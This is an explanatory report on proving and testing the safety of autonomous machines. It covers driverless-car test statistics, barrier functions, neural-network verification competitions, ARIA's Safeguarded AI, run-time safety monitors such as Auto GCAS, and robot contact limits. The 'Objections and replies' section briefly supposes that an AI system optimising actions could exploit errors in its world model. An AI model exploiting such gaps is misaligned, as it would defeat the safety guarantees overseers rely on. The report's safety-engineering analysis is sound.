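Littlewood and Strigini accept that fast computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, but they argue that the doubt is now about whether the test equipment and the "oracle", the means of deciding whether each response was correct, can be trusted. The correct response may be obvious for a shutdown system, but engineers may disagree about whether a car in traffic should have braked.

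Slow systems also gain far more from faster testing. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day, each taking a tenth of a second to test, would need about 1.3 years of testing before its first expected failure at their target rate. A flight controller with ten inputs a second would need more than a million years. Cars have the same problem as the flight controller, although testers can spread the work over many computers.

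### Predicting deaths from smaller crashes

Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths on American roads, so a test that counts injuries needs about a seventieth of the distance of one that counts deaths. Jäger, Krolo and Jäger (2025), in *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*, used data on ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had one crash with a meaningful risk of injury per 85,000 miles. They assumed that one of two drivers is usually responsible, so they doubled the distance to 170,000 miles, then multiplied it by three. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 510,000 miles in the city without causing such a crash.

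That would be direct evidence about injuries. Using it to predict deaths requires assuming that cars which avoid small crashes also avoid fatal ones. The blog Driverless Future criticises Kalra and Paddock for ignoring this connection and argues that a machine with fewer minor crashes than people is unlikely to cause substantially more deaths, but it offers no data. The connection is plausible, but it might not hold for a machine that never gets distracted in slow traffic yet occasionally fails to recognise an obstacle at 65 miles per hour. Such a machine could avoid thousands of bumper scrapes and still cause rare fatal crashes.

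Researchers can check the assumption one step at a time. They can use damage-only crashes to predict injuries and compare the prediction with the injuries that occur, separately for city streets and freeways. They cannot check the last step, from serious injuries to deaths, until enough deaths have occurred.

Disengagements, in which a test driver or the system itself ends automated driving, are even more common, but their trends can differ by cause. Jäger and colleagues found that disengagements of Waymo's test cars due to software faults fell markedly after about six months, while those due to perception errors did not. Zhao and colleagues consider such trends useful for planning but unsuitable as a basis for safety decisions.

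Records of minor failures also have to be detailed. Salako and Muhammad show that if a log counts a safety monitor's mistakes without distinguishing needless braking from missed dangers, even an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. A more detailed log would still not show what would have happened if the monitor had not braked, so engineers have to reconstruct that with a model that may be wrong.

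### Software updates and new cities

Applied strictly, the zero-failure rule resets T to zero whenever the machine changes. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit on how much worse it could make the system. Moving to a new city doesn't change the software, but it changes how often the car meets steep hills, cyclists or heavy rain. Discarding all earlier evidence seems wasteful, and a company that updates its cars every few weeks would never complete 275 million miles on one version. But keeping all the earlier evidence assumes that the change did no harm.

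Zhao and colleagues offer a calculation between these extremes. Suppose version A has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough for the assessor with 90% initial confidence. The distance that version B then needs depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no worse than A:

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| Complete certainty | None |
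| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the 69 million miles needed to test A from scratch because the assessor had a strong belief about A itself, but has only a comparison for B. With 80% confidence in that comparison, there could still be a 20% chance that A is nearly perfect and B is slightly worse than human drivers, and driving A further can't remove that doubt. The same table applies to a car that moves from one city to another.

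Few companies have a record of updates that could, on its own, justify 99% confidence that the next one will be harmless. For a development method that has succeeded n times out of n, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability of success next time as (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), if nothing else is known. Three harmless updates in a row therefore justify 80% confidence, and 99% requires 98. Somebody would also have to establish that each of those 98 was harmless, which is the same problem as establishing it for the next update. Evidence about what an update changed could justify more confidence, but such evidence is much easier to obtain for a few lines of ordinary code than for a retrained network.

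Changes in the surroundings are easier to measure. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a car with unchanged software that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. In their example, adverse situations fall from 14% to 9% of all situations, which they take as grounds for 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand failure-free winter scenarios can then replace about 120 summer ones, and additional winter driving helps less and less. Weather and traffic records can confirm the percentages, but they can't rule out a weakness that matters more in summer, such as trouble with low sun, if nobody has listed that condition as adverse. The researchers leave software updates to future work.

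Insurers face the same problem when they set a premium for a city where driverless cars have never operated. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) treats each software release as an abrupt change in risk and combines evidence across versions and cities. Using data on 648 Waymo crashes in four cities, the model gave each city's own record between 12% and 46% of the weight and the rest to the overall pattern. The model can also give more weight to cities with similar roads and traffic, but Jang estimates that detecting whether its learned measure of similarity improves the predictions would take data from about twelve cities. An insurer can tolerate that uncertainty because a premium set too high in one city may offset one set too low in another, but people injured in a city that is more dangerous than expected are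 not helped by another city being safer.

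## Mathematical proofs of safe behaviour

Tests cover only the situations that arise in them, whereas a mathematical proof can cover infinitely many, including ones nobody has driven or simulated.

A proof of safe behaviour needs a model, a property and a method of deduction. The model is a set of equations or rules that describe how the machine and its surroundings can change. The property is a precise statement of what must always or never happen, for example that the gap to the car ahead stays above zero. The deduction shows that every behaviour the model allows has the property.

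The model used in a proof must allow for every way the car ahead might brake, for example, but it doesn't have to predict when that car will brake. If the model leaves out too many possibilities, something may happen in real traffic that the proof doesn't cover. But a model can also include so many possibilities that no useful machine could be proved safe, because a car could only be ready for all of them by staying parked.

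If the proof is correct, harm can't occur more often than reality departs from the model. Engineers can look for these departures by testing each part separately, such as the brakes on a test rig and the camera on stored images, instead of waiting for crashes.

### Reachability analysis

Reachability analysis tracks all of a system's possible motions at once. The software starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in a moment later. It then repeats the calculation from the new set. If no set contains a harmful state, the harm can't occur in the period covered.

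Suppose a factory cart is braking as it approaches a stationary worker. In this invented example, the worker is 5.0 to 5.2 metres away, the cart is moving at 1.9 to 2.1 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 0.8 to 1.0 metres per second every second.

| Time | Distance to the worker (metres) | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 5.0 to 5.2 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| 1 second | 3.3 to 3.8 | 0.9 to 1.3 |
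| 2 seconds | 2.4 to 3.4 | 0 to 0.5 |
| 3 seconds | 2.2 to 3.4 | 0 |

The cart stops at least 2.2 metres from the worker, whatever the exact values. The table includes the worst combination, which a thousand simulated runs might all miss.

The table also includes states that can't occur. After one second, it includes a cart that is 3.3 metres away and moving at 0.9 metres per second, but only the fastest cart with the weakest brakes gets that close, and it is still moving at 1.3 metres per second. These extra states never make a proof wrong, but they accumulate from step to step, and if they spread into the harmful region, the software can't prove that a safe machine is safe. Tools therefore use shapes that fit the possible states more tightly than simple ranges do, or split the starting set into pieces and analyse each separately.

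The calculation is harder when a neural network controls the machine. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which four tools tackled 12 problems of this kind. In one problem, a car travelling at about 30 metres per second is 79 to 100 metres behind another car when the car in front starts to slow down. A network with five layers of 20 neurons adjusts the following car's acceleration every tenth of a second. The tool has to show that for the next five seconds the gap stays above 10 metres plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds, a total of about 52 metres at the starting speed. Each of the network's 50 outputs in that time depends on the state that the earlier ones produced, so the tool has to alternate between bounding the network's possible outputs and bounding the car's possible motions.

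A successful proof would cover five seconds of one manoeuvre. One of the four tools, immrax, also analyses a slightly different controller, because it treats the network as if it responded continuously instead of at intervals. Sasaki and colleagues add that verification methods still can't handle the very large networks in many real applications.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function makes it possible to prove safety without calculating future states. The engineer looks for a function h of the system's state that is negative in every harmful state. The safe set consists of the states where h is zero or more. The system stays in this set if it starts there and always satisfies

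> dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero, and at zero it can't fall at all. Solving the inequality gives h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−αt), which can't be negative if h(0) isn't.

For a reactor that must stay at or below 200°C, h can be defined as 200 minus the temperature. If α is 0.1 per minute, the temperature may rise by at most αh, which is 5 degrees a minute at 150°C, 1 degree a minute at 190°C and zero at 200°C. A controller that obeys these limits can never overheat the reactor.

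The proof holds only if the machine always has some action that satisfies the condition. If the reaction still heats the vessel by 2 degrees a minute at 190°C with the cooling fully on, no controller can keep to the limit of 1 degree a minute, and the proof fails. The engineer then has to find a function with a smaller safe set, so that cooling starts earlier.

A car approaching a stationary obstacle has the same difficulty. The distance d is not a valid barrier function by itself, since a moving car can't stop at the instant d reaches zero. Subtracting the braking distance solves the problem:

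> h = d − v²/(2b)

Here v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration under full braking. When the car brakes fully, d and the braking distance both shrink at the rate v, so h stays constant. A car that starts braking while h is above zero therefore stops short of the obstacle.

People can rarely find such functions by hand for complicated machines, so researchers train neural networks to act as h and then verify the result. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on 12 queries about these networks. The tools had to check whether a system inside the safe set obeys its safety limits and never leaves the set. The best tools proved six of the queries and found counterexamples to the other six. These control tasks had two to six variables, far fewer than it takes to describe a busy junction.

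Engineers can also enforce the barrier condition during operation, by correcting any command that would break it.

### A provably safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, applied similar reasoning to traffic. A car with others on all sides can't guarantee that nobody will hit it, so they aim to prove that the car never causes a collision. Their rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, formalise five pieces of common sense, including not hitting anybody from behind and not cutting in recklessly.

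For two cars in one lane, the smallest safe gap is

> d = v₁ρ + aρ²/2 + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. The rear car's speed is v₁ and the front car's is v₂. The rear car takes a time ρ to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (45 miles per hour), ρ is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8:

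> 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 metres

The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes. By then it is travelling at 21 metres per second in the worst case, and needs another 55.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 25 metres.

The proof works by induction. A gap shorter than d counts as dangerous. When the gap becomes dangerous, the rear car has half a second to respond, after which it must brake at 4 metres per second squared or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it has stopped, it must not set off until the gap is safe. When the gap first becomes dangerous, it is still just long enough for the rear car to stop in time, so the cars do not collide before the gap is safe again or the rear car is stationary. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes dangerous, so the proof holds for a journey of any length.

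*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about moving systems, to formalise the rules for motion along a lane and prove that no collisions occur. It also converts the model into Python code while preserving the proof. Engineers can run that code in a simulator and use any discrepancies to correct the model.

If worn tyres or a patch of ice limit the rear car's braking to 2 metres per second squared, the car needs 110.25 metres to stop from 21 metres per second, and the safe gap becomes 95.5 metres. A car following at 40.4 metres will hit the stationary car ahead at about 15 metres per second, or 33 miles per hour. The theorem is still true, but it assumes that the rear car can brake at 4 metres per second squared.

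On a slippery road where both cars can brake at only 2 m/s², a gap of 20.5 metres is enough. The danger arises when the front car can brake harder than the rear car, and the rear car can't measure this difference.

Choosing the numbers is therefore a decision about risk. If the rear car assumes the car ahead could stop instantly, the gap in the example rises to 65 metres, or more than three seconds of driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that such caution would prevent normal traffic flow, and they want regulators to set the values. A few cars can brake harder than any value of B that keeps traffic moving, so a regulator who chooses such a value also accepts some rate of collisions.

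### Proofs about neural networks

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety takes speeds and distances as given. In a real car they come largely from neural networks, which developers can also try to verify.

An early target for such proofs was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. One version uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons. Each network receives five numbers that describe an encounter with another aircraft and scores five possible pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. In 2017, researchers specified ten properties for these networks. One was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Checking one property on one network took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished.

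Each neuron calculates a weighted sum of its inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero if it isn't. Verification is difficult because 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons, far too many to check separately. Verification tools instead calculate ranges, much as in the table for the factory cart, and split the problem when the ranges are too wide.

For example, suppose an input x lies between 1 and 2. One neuron doubles it, another passes it on unchanged, and the output is the doubled value minus the unchanged one. The output always equals x, but a tool that tracks only ranges subtracts the range 1 to 2 from the range 2 to 4 and gets 0 to 3, so it can't prove that the output stays above 0.4. If the tool splits the input range at 1.5, it gets 0.5 to 2 for the lower half and 1 to 2.5 for the upper half. Both are above 0.4, so the proof succeeds.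 The best current tools run on graphics processors and also track how neurons depend on each other, which reduces the number of splits.

In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of about two minutes for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. A counterexample is an input for which a single answer from the network breaks a property. It does not necessarily lead to a crash, because the network may correct its advice a moment later. Determining whether a crash could follow requires reachability analysis of the whole encounter. Sasaki and colleagues include such a problem, in which a related system advises a pilot every second whether to climb or descend. The aim is to keep the aircraft from coming within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other.

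The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network. In all 18 queries, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved that the classifier's answer stays the same when somebody slightly alters an image. The alterations ranged from changing one pixel to changing all 150,528 values in the image.

Size is only part of the difficulty, as other results that Ladner and colleagues report make clear:

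| Networks | Change to the image | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | Small changes to one or more pixels | 18 of 18 queries proved |
| Indoor object recognition | Tiny camera movements, such as 0.01 millimetres | 93 of 100 proved, 6 refuted |
| Hard queries about six image classifiers | Small changes to all pixels | 27 of 60 proved, 11 refuted |
| Traffic-sign recognition | Changes of various sizes to all pixels | None of 45 proved, 36 refuted |

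A camera on a moving car shifts by more than a hundredth of a millimetre between any two images, so even the successful proofs cover very little of what the car will encounter. They show that the network's answer doesn't change near one particular image, not that the network recognises a pedestrian. Nobody can state that second property, which matters most, without a specification of a pedestrian in pixels.

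The tools can make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. On a set of 50 cruise-control queries, the winner reported 34 proofs, while two other tools each reported 17 counterexamples. These add up to 51, so at least one query must have been both proved and refuted. The likely cause is rounding, because the rules accept a counterexample that falls short of violating the property by up to 0.0001. The organisers want each tool eventually to output its proof in a form that a separate program can check.

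### Perception contracts

Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* describes how Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues avoid having to define a pedestrian or a lane in pixels. They first assume that the vehicle perceives its surroundings perfectly and that its controller is safe under that assumption. Then they work out how much perception error the controller can tolerate. The result is a perception contract, a commitment that the vision system's error will stay within a stated range. The magazine compares this to a speedometer that is never wrong by more than 5 mph, so a driver can avoid speeding by keeping the reading 5 mph below the limit.

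In another example with invented numbers, a car 1.9 metres wide has 0.8 metres to spare on each side when centred in a lane 3.5 metres wide. An engineer has proved that the controller keeps the car's estimated position within 0.5 metres of the lane's centre. If the vision system's estimate is never wrong by more than 0.25 metres, the car's true position is always within 0.75 metres of the centre, and the car stays in its lane. The proof depends only on the size of the estimate's error, so it holds however complicated the vision system's neural network is.

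Mitra's team then uses statistics to check whether the network keeps to the contract. By the zero-failure rule, 30,000 independent images without a violation would support a rate of at most one in 10,000. At ten images a second, that still allows one violation every 17 minutes. A single bad estimate may do no harm, since the next one corrects it a tenth of a second later. But low sun can spoil hundreds of images in a row, and those failures are not independent. Engineers therefore have to state the fog, rain and glare in which the contract holds, and test in those conditions.

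Mitra's team has proved that lane tracking for cars and landing systems for aircraft are safe under such contracts. In early 2024 the aerospace company Sierra Nevada was testing the guarantees while landing a drone on an aircraft carrier, and Boeing planned to try them on an experimental aeroplane that year. The method suits lanes and runways because the error is a distance or an angle. A contract that covers the network failing to detect a child is much harder to write, because there is no estimate whose error an engineer could bound. Boeing wants guarantees for lining up with the runway and for checking that it is clear, but the improvement it reported from simulations was in alignment.

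### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this kind of proof to AI systems in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a developer supply a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification within the world model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as a limit on the probability of harm.

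Critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that AI systems may soon be at least as critical, so the standards for them should be at least as strict. Above some level of risk or capability, they would make the developer responsible for demonstrating safety.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme designed by David Dalrymple that began in 2024. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper", a system that would let powerful AI act in safety-critical settings only with verified guarantees. An archived call for applications on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page suggested using the gatekeeper to optimise energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunication networks. Successful demonstrations were supposed to persuade governments and companies to adopt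 gatekeepers for powerful AI everywhere.

In November 2025 the programme cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialised AI for writing the models and proofs. Dalrymple said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. The money went to software tools that such models can use to write and check proofs.

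Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, set out the new plan in May 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann gives the same reason and adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million. ARIA also dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems, though existing projects of that kind continue to their scheduled end.

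ARIA says it chose cybersecurity because the problem is urgent and software offers faster feedback. Software can also be modelled almost exactly. A programming language has fixed rules, so a proof about a program depends on far fewer guesses than a proof about traffic. Ammann cites an American military programme in which software with formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. But a proof that nobody can hijack a helicopter's computer doesn't show that the helicopter will avoid a power line. Ammann keeps energy, transport, industrial processes and medical devices as later goals, and ARIA's programme is due to end in late 2027.

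### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly object that nobody has a complete model of a street, let alone of a human body. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues similarly argue that even if a simulator predicts the right accident rate for one driving system, it may be wrong about a new one, which might act oddly and confuse human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't include. A world model could fail in the same way. An AI system that searches for efficient actions might also be especially likely to find the model's errors, because an error can make an action look more efficient than it is.

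An incomplete model can still cover everything that matters if its ranges are wide enough. This approach works well for a robot arm in a fenced cell, where the arm's mass and braking force vary little. On a street, the ranges have to include a cyclist who swerves and a lorry that sheds its load, and a car that always prepares for both will hardly move. Tissue is even harder to model because it stretches, bleeds and differs between patients. The practical response is to prove something narrower. For example, an engineer can prove that a surgical arm never enters a marked region or exceeds a stated force without modelling how the patient will heal.

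Properties can also be hard to state. "Never collide" is precise, but a parked car satisfies it, so engineers need a second property that requires the car to make progress. Neither property rules out driving into an empty construction zone. Rules such as giving way considerately depend on custom, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as reasonable care changes over time. Ammann suggests that some specifications should limit how much more likely the system can make harm, compared with doing nothing. This suits surgery, where not operating also carries risks, but someone must still estimate those risks and decide how much extra risk is acceptable. Part of her programme therefore studies how the people affected could take part in these decisions.

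Sensors raise a different problem, because a proof about distances fails if the measured distances are wrong. A surgical arm proven to stay 5 millimetres from the bile duct will still injure the patient if the vision system has labelled the wrong duct. Almost all such injuries by human surgeons result from this kind of misperception. Perception contracts help where the error has a measurable size. For missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on at least two independent sensing systems, and they calculate that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then support a rate of one death per billion hours. The arithmetic is plausible, because 100,000 hours without a failure supports a rate of about one failure per 33,000 hours for each system, which is enough if the two are independent. But testing can't confirm independence at that level, as Butler and Finelli showed for software.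 A camera and a radar are less alike than two programs written for the same task, but heavy spray may degrade both.

Another objection used to be that the work of proving a program correct grew out of proportion to the program's size. AI is quickly making that less of a barrier. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built a verification tool called Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It came second among the 13 tools in the 2026 competition, with 97% of the winner's score and no recorded errors. An AI system doesn't have to be trustworthy to write a useful proof, because a small, separate checking program can reject any step that doesn't follow.

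Fast proof checking also helps with software updates. A new version of a driving system may need millions more test miles, but a computer can check a new proof overnight. If the assumptions about the brakes and sensors haven't changed, the existing evidence for them remains valid.

However, no checking program can confirm that a model resembles a real street or that a specification includes every harm people care about. Ammann acknowledges that as AI takes over the proving, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, and she wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions and awkward cases in them. She adds that anyone relying on a proof needs good reason to believe it is about the system in question. For a machine already in operation, she proposes monitors that check whether sensor readings still fit the model, so that the machine can respond when an assumption fails.

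## Independent safety monitors in aircraft and factories

Even if engineers can't prove that a whole driverless car is safe, they can often prove that a small part of it is. They can use this by placing a safety monitor, which is a simpler, separate system, between the main controller and the machine. The monitor checks the main controller and overrides it before the machine crosses a limit. Control engineers call this run time assurance, because the checking happens while the machine is running.

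### How a monitor takes over

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a common version with four parts. The main controller does the job as well as it can, and may be a person, a neural network or any other program. The backup controller performs one or a few simple manoeuvres, such as braking to a halt. The monitor predicts whether the machine is about to break a safety limit, and a switch selects which controller's commands reach the motors.

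Suppose, using invented numbers, that a factory cart is heading for a wall at a steady 2 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 1 metre per second every second. Ten times a second, the monitor reads the cart's speed and its distance from the wall. It then calculates where the cart would stop if it followed the main controller's command for one more tenth of a second and then braked fully. The cart would roll 0.2 metres and then need 2 metres to stop. If the wall is more than 2.2 metres away, the main controller's command goes through. Otherwise the switch gives control to the backup, which brakes.

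The cart never hits the wall, because the monitor lets a command through only after checking that the cart could still brake in time after carrying it out. Like a barrier function, the monitor has to act well before the machine reaches the limit.

Designers also have to decide when the monitor should return control to the main controller. Some monitors do so as soon as the danger has passed, while others wait for a further condition, such as a reset by a human operator. Returning control too soon can make the machine switch abruptly back and forth between its two controllers near the safety limit. A filter based on a barrier function avoids this by changing each command only as much as safety requires, but it needs more computation.

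The guarantee depends on the monitor, the switch, the backup and the sensors that supply them, not on how the main controller chooses its commands, so that controller can be an unverified neural network. The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that Hobbs and colleagues describe, for example, lets anyone submit a program through its website to drive its small wheeled robots. The staff don't verify the programs, because a filter alters any command that would make two robots collide.

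This also means that when engineers update the main controller's software, the proof about the monitor still holds, and they don't have to prove safety again for the harms that the monitor covers.

The quality of the main controller still matters. Suppose a driving network heads for a collision once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor fails to prevent one in 10,000 of those collisions. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the car crashes once in 10 million hours. If an update makes the network head for a collision 100 times as often, the car crashes once in 100,000 hours, even though the monitor works as well as before. Hobbs and colleagues therefore regard a monitor as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it. They also advise against using a monitor where a simple, verifiable controller would do the job, since a monitor adds cost, parts that can fail and ways for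 hackers to attack.

### Ground collision avoidance on fighter jets

The best-known system of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), monitors a human pilot. It entered service on US Air Force F-16s in late 2014. It is meant to prevent crashes in which pilots fly a working aircraft into the ground, often because they are disoriented or have passed out under high acceleration. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS*, a page by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin.

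The system combines the aircraft's position and motion with a model of its performance and a digital map of the terrain. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. When that path comes within a safety buffer around the terrain, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. It returns control as soon as the path ahead is clear. Using one fixed manoeuvre, instead of calculating the best escape each time, let the designers verify it in advance.

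The most famous Auto GCAS rescue took place over Arizona in May 2016. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* dates it to the 5th and identifies the pilot as a member of an allied air force. Hobbs and colleagues recount that the student passed out in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another jet, ordered him three times over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Lockheed Martin adds that the student woke up during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself.

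In December 2026 the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli business said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install it on its F-16s. Lockheed Martin's page gives the same totals, but parts of that page date from before June 2019, so the count may be out of date.

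The system's reliability is less certain than its rescues suggest. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, a page by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, states that it can prevent 98% of these crashes. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes the 98% as a design figure based on past accidents. There have been too few rescues to confirm this figure. If the system had been needed 12 times and had worked every time, the upper 95% confidence bound on its failure rate would still be about 22%. Supporting a 98% success rate with the same confidence would take about 150 rescues without a failure.

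Counting rescues also takes some judgement, because a disoriented pilot might have noticed the ground in time, while an unconscious one in a steep dive would almost certainly have died.

### Limiting needless interventions

Older systems only warned the pilot. That didn't help pilots who were unconscious, and false alarms led other pilots to distrust the warnings. Auto GCAS takes control, which is more effective but more intrusive, and pilots can switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off.

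The designers therefore gave first priority to doing no harm, second to not interfering with the mission, and third to preventing collisions. The system stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, and also if the aircraft is too slow for the manoeuvre or a subsystem it depends on has failed. Pilots can interrupt a recovery and can choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

To find out what counts as interference, researchers in a 1995 study asked pilots to fly towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and to pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. The pilots then rated their anxiety and the timing of each recovery. Earlier work had measured height, but the researchers measured the time left before even an immediate recovery would scrape the ground. They concluded that pilots wouldn't regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it began with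 less than 1.5 seconds left.

Auto GCAS therefore has a window of 1.5 seconds between acting too early and acting too late. An aircraft at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in that time. Any error in the map, the navigation or the predicted manoeuvre uses up part of the window.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it did not give false alarms. The pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which was the one they had learned in training, and they liked the two arrows on the head-up display that move together as a recovery approaches. The researchers saw a risk that pilots could use the arrows to judge how close to the ground they can fly. Pilots who rely on the system to rescue them will need it more often.

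*Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* evaluated another version of the technology, part of a NASA project, that lacked such careful tuning. This version prevented 98.5% of collisions in more than 60,000 simulated situations. But on data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have intervened needlessly on over 30%, especially near airports, so pilots would be unlikely to leave it switched on.

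The right balance depends on the consequences of an unnecessary intervention. Lift doors can reopen for a shadow because the passengers lose only a few seconds, but a driverless car that brakes hard for a shadow may cause a collision behind it.

### Keeping a robot away from people

Factories long relied on fences to separate robots from workers, and they still fence off many of the kinds of fast, heavy arms that have killed people. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification, gave detailed rules for working without a fence, and the 2025 revision of the robot standard ISO 10218 incorporated them. An unfenced robot can either stop before anyone reaches it or move so gently that contact does little harm.

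The method of stopping in time is called speed and separation monitoring. A laser scanner or similar sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety controller stops the robot if that distance falls below

> S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_rT_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react, T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop, and B is how far it travels while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

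Take a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in safety standards, and a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot stops in another 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres:

> 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) + 1 × 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.89 metres

This distance excludes the allowances C and Z, which can be large. A scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane at ankle height can't detect an outstretched arm, and the allowance for an arm can exceed a metre, so the total distance may be more than double this figure.

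Most of the 0.89 metres is the distance the person covers, because the formula assumes they keep walking until the robot has stopped. Slowing the robot as someone approaches reduces the total, mainly because a slower arm stops sooner. If the arm in the example moved at 0.25 metres per second and could stop in 0.1 seconds and 0.01 metres, the total would fall to about 0.36 metres.

The calculation has the same form as the safe following distance for cars, and it also fails when an assumption is wrong. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in 0.4 seconds, so with a margin of only 0.89 metres they would reach the arm before it stopped.

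A neural network can plan the arm's movements in such a cell without changing the calculation, provided the safety controller enforces the speed limit and the stop. The scanner can treat anything that enters the zone as a person, so it doesn't need to recognise people. A false alarm only pauses production briefly.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

The other method, power and force limiting, allows contact. The robot is usually light and rounded, and its safety controller limits its speed and stops it when sensors detect an unexpected force. ISO/TS 15066 sets force limits for each part of the body, with a higher limit for a brief knock than for a squeeze, such as when a hand is trapped against a table.

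The force of a knock depends on the robot's speed and mass and on how stiff the body is at that point. The specification treats the body part as a spring, which gives a maximum speed of

> v = F ÷ √(μk)

where F is the force limit and k is the stiffness. The combined mass μ equals 1 ÷ (1/m_h + 1/m_r), where m_h is the mass of the body part and m_r is the moving mass of the robot. For a robot with a moving mass of 10 kilograms, the formula gives these speeds:

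| Body part | Limit for a squeeze (newtons) | Limit for a knock (newtons) | Highest robot speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 140 | 280 | 0.63 |
| Abdomen | 110 | 220 | 0.78 |
| Upper arm | 150 | 300 | 1.14 |
| Hand | 140 | 280 | 1.36 |

A hand can tolerate being hit by a faster robot than the chest can, because the hand is light and, if it is free to move, the robot pushes it aside. The specification gives no limit for knocks to the face or skull, and designers have to prevent such contact.

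The specification sets separate limits on pressure, based on experiments with volunteers. Researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small, flat probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 healthy adults, pushing harder until each volunteer reported pain. The specification sets its limit at the 75th percentile of these thresholds, so about three-quarters of the volunteers felt pain at the permitted pressure. Permitted contact can therefore hurt a worker, but the limit is well below what would injure a healthy adult.

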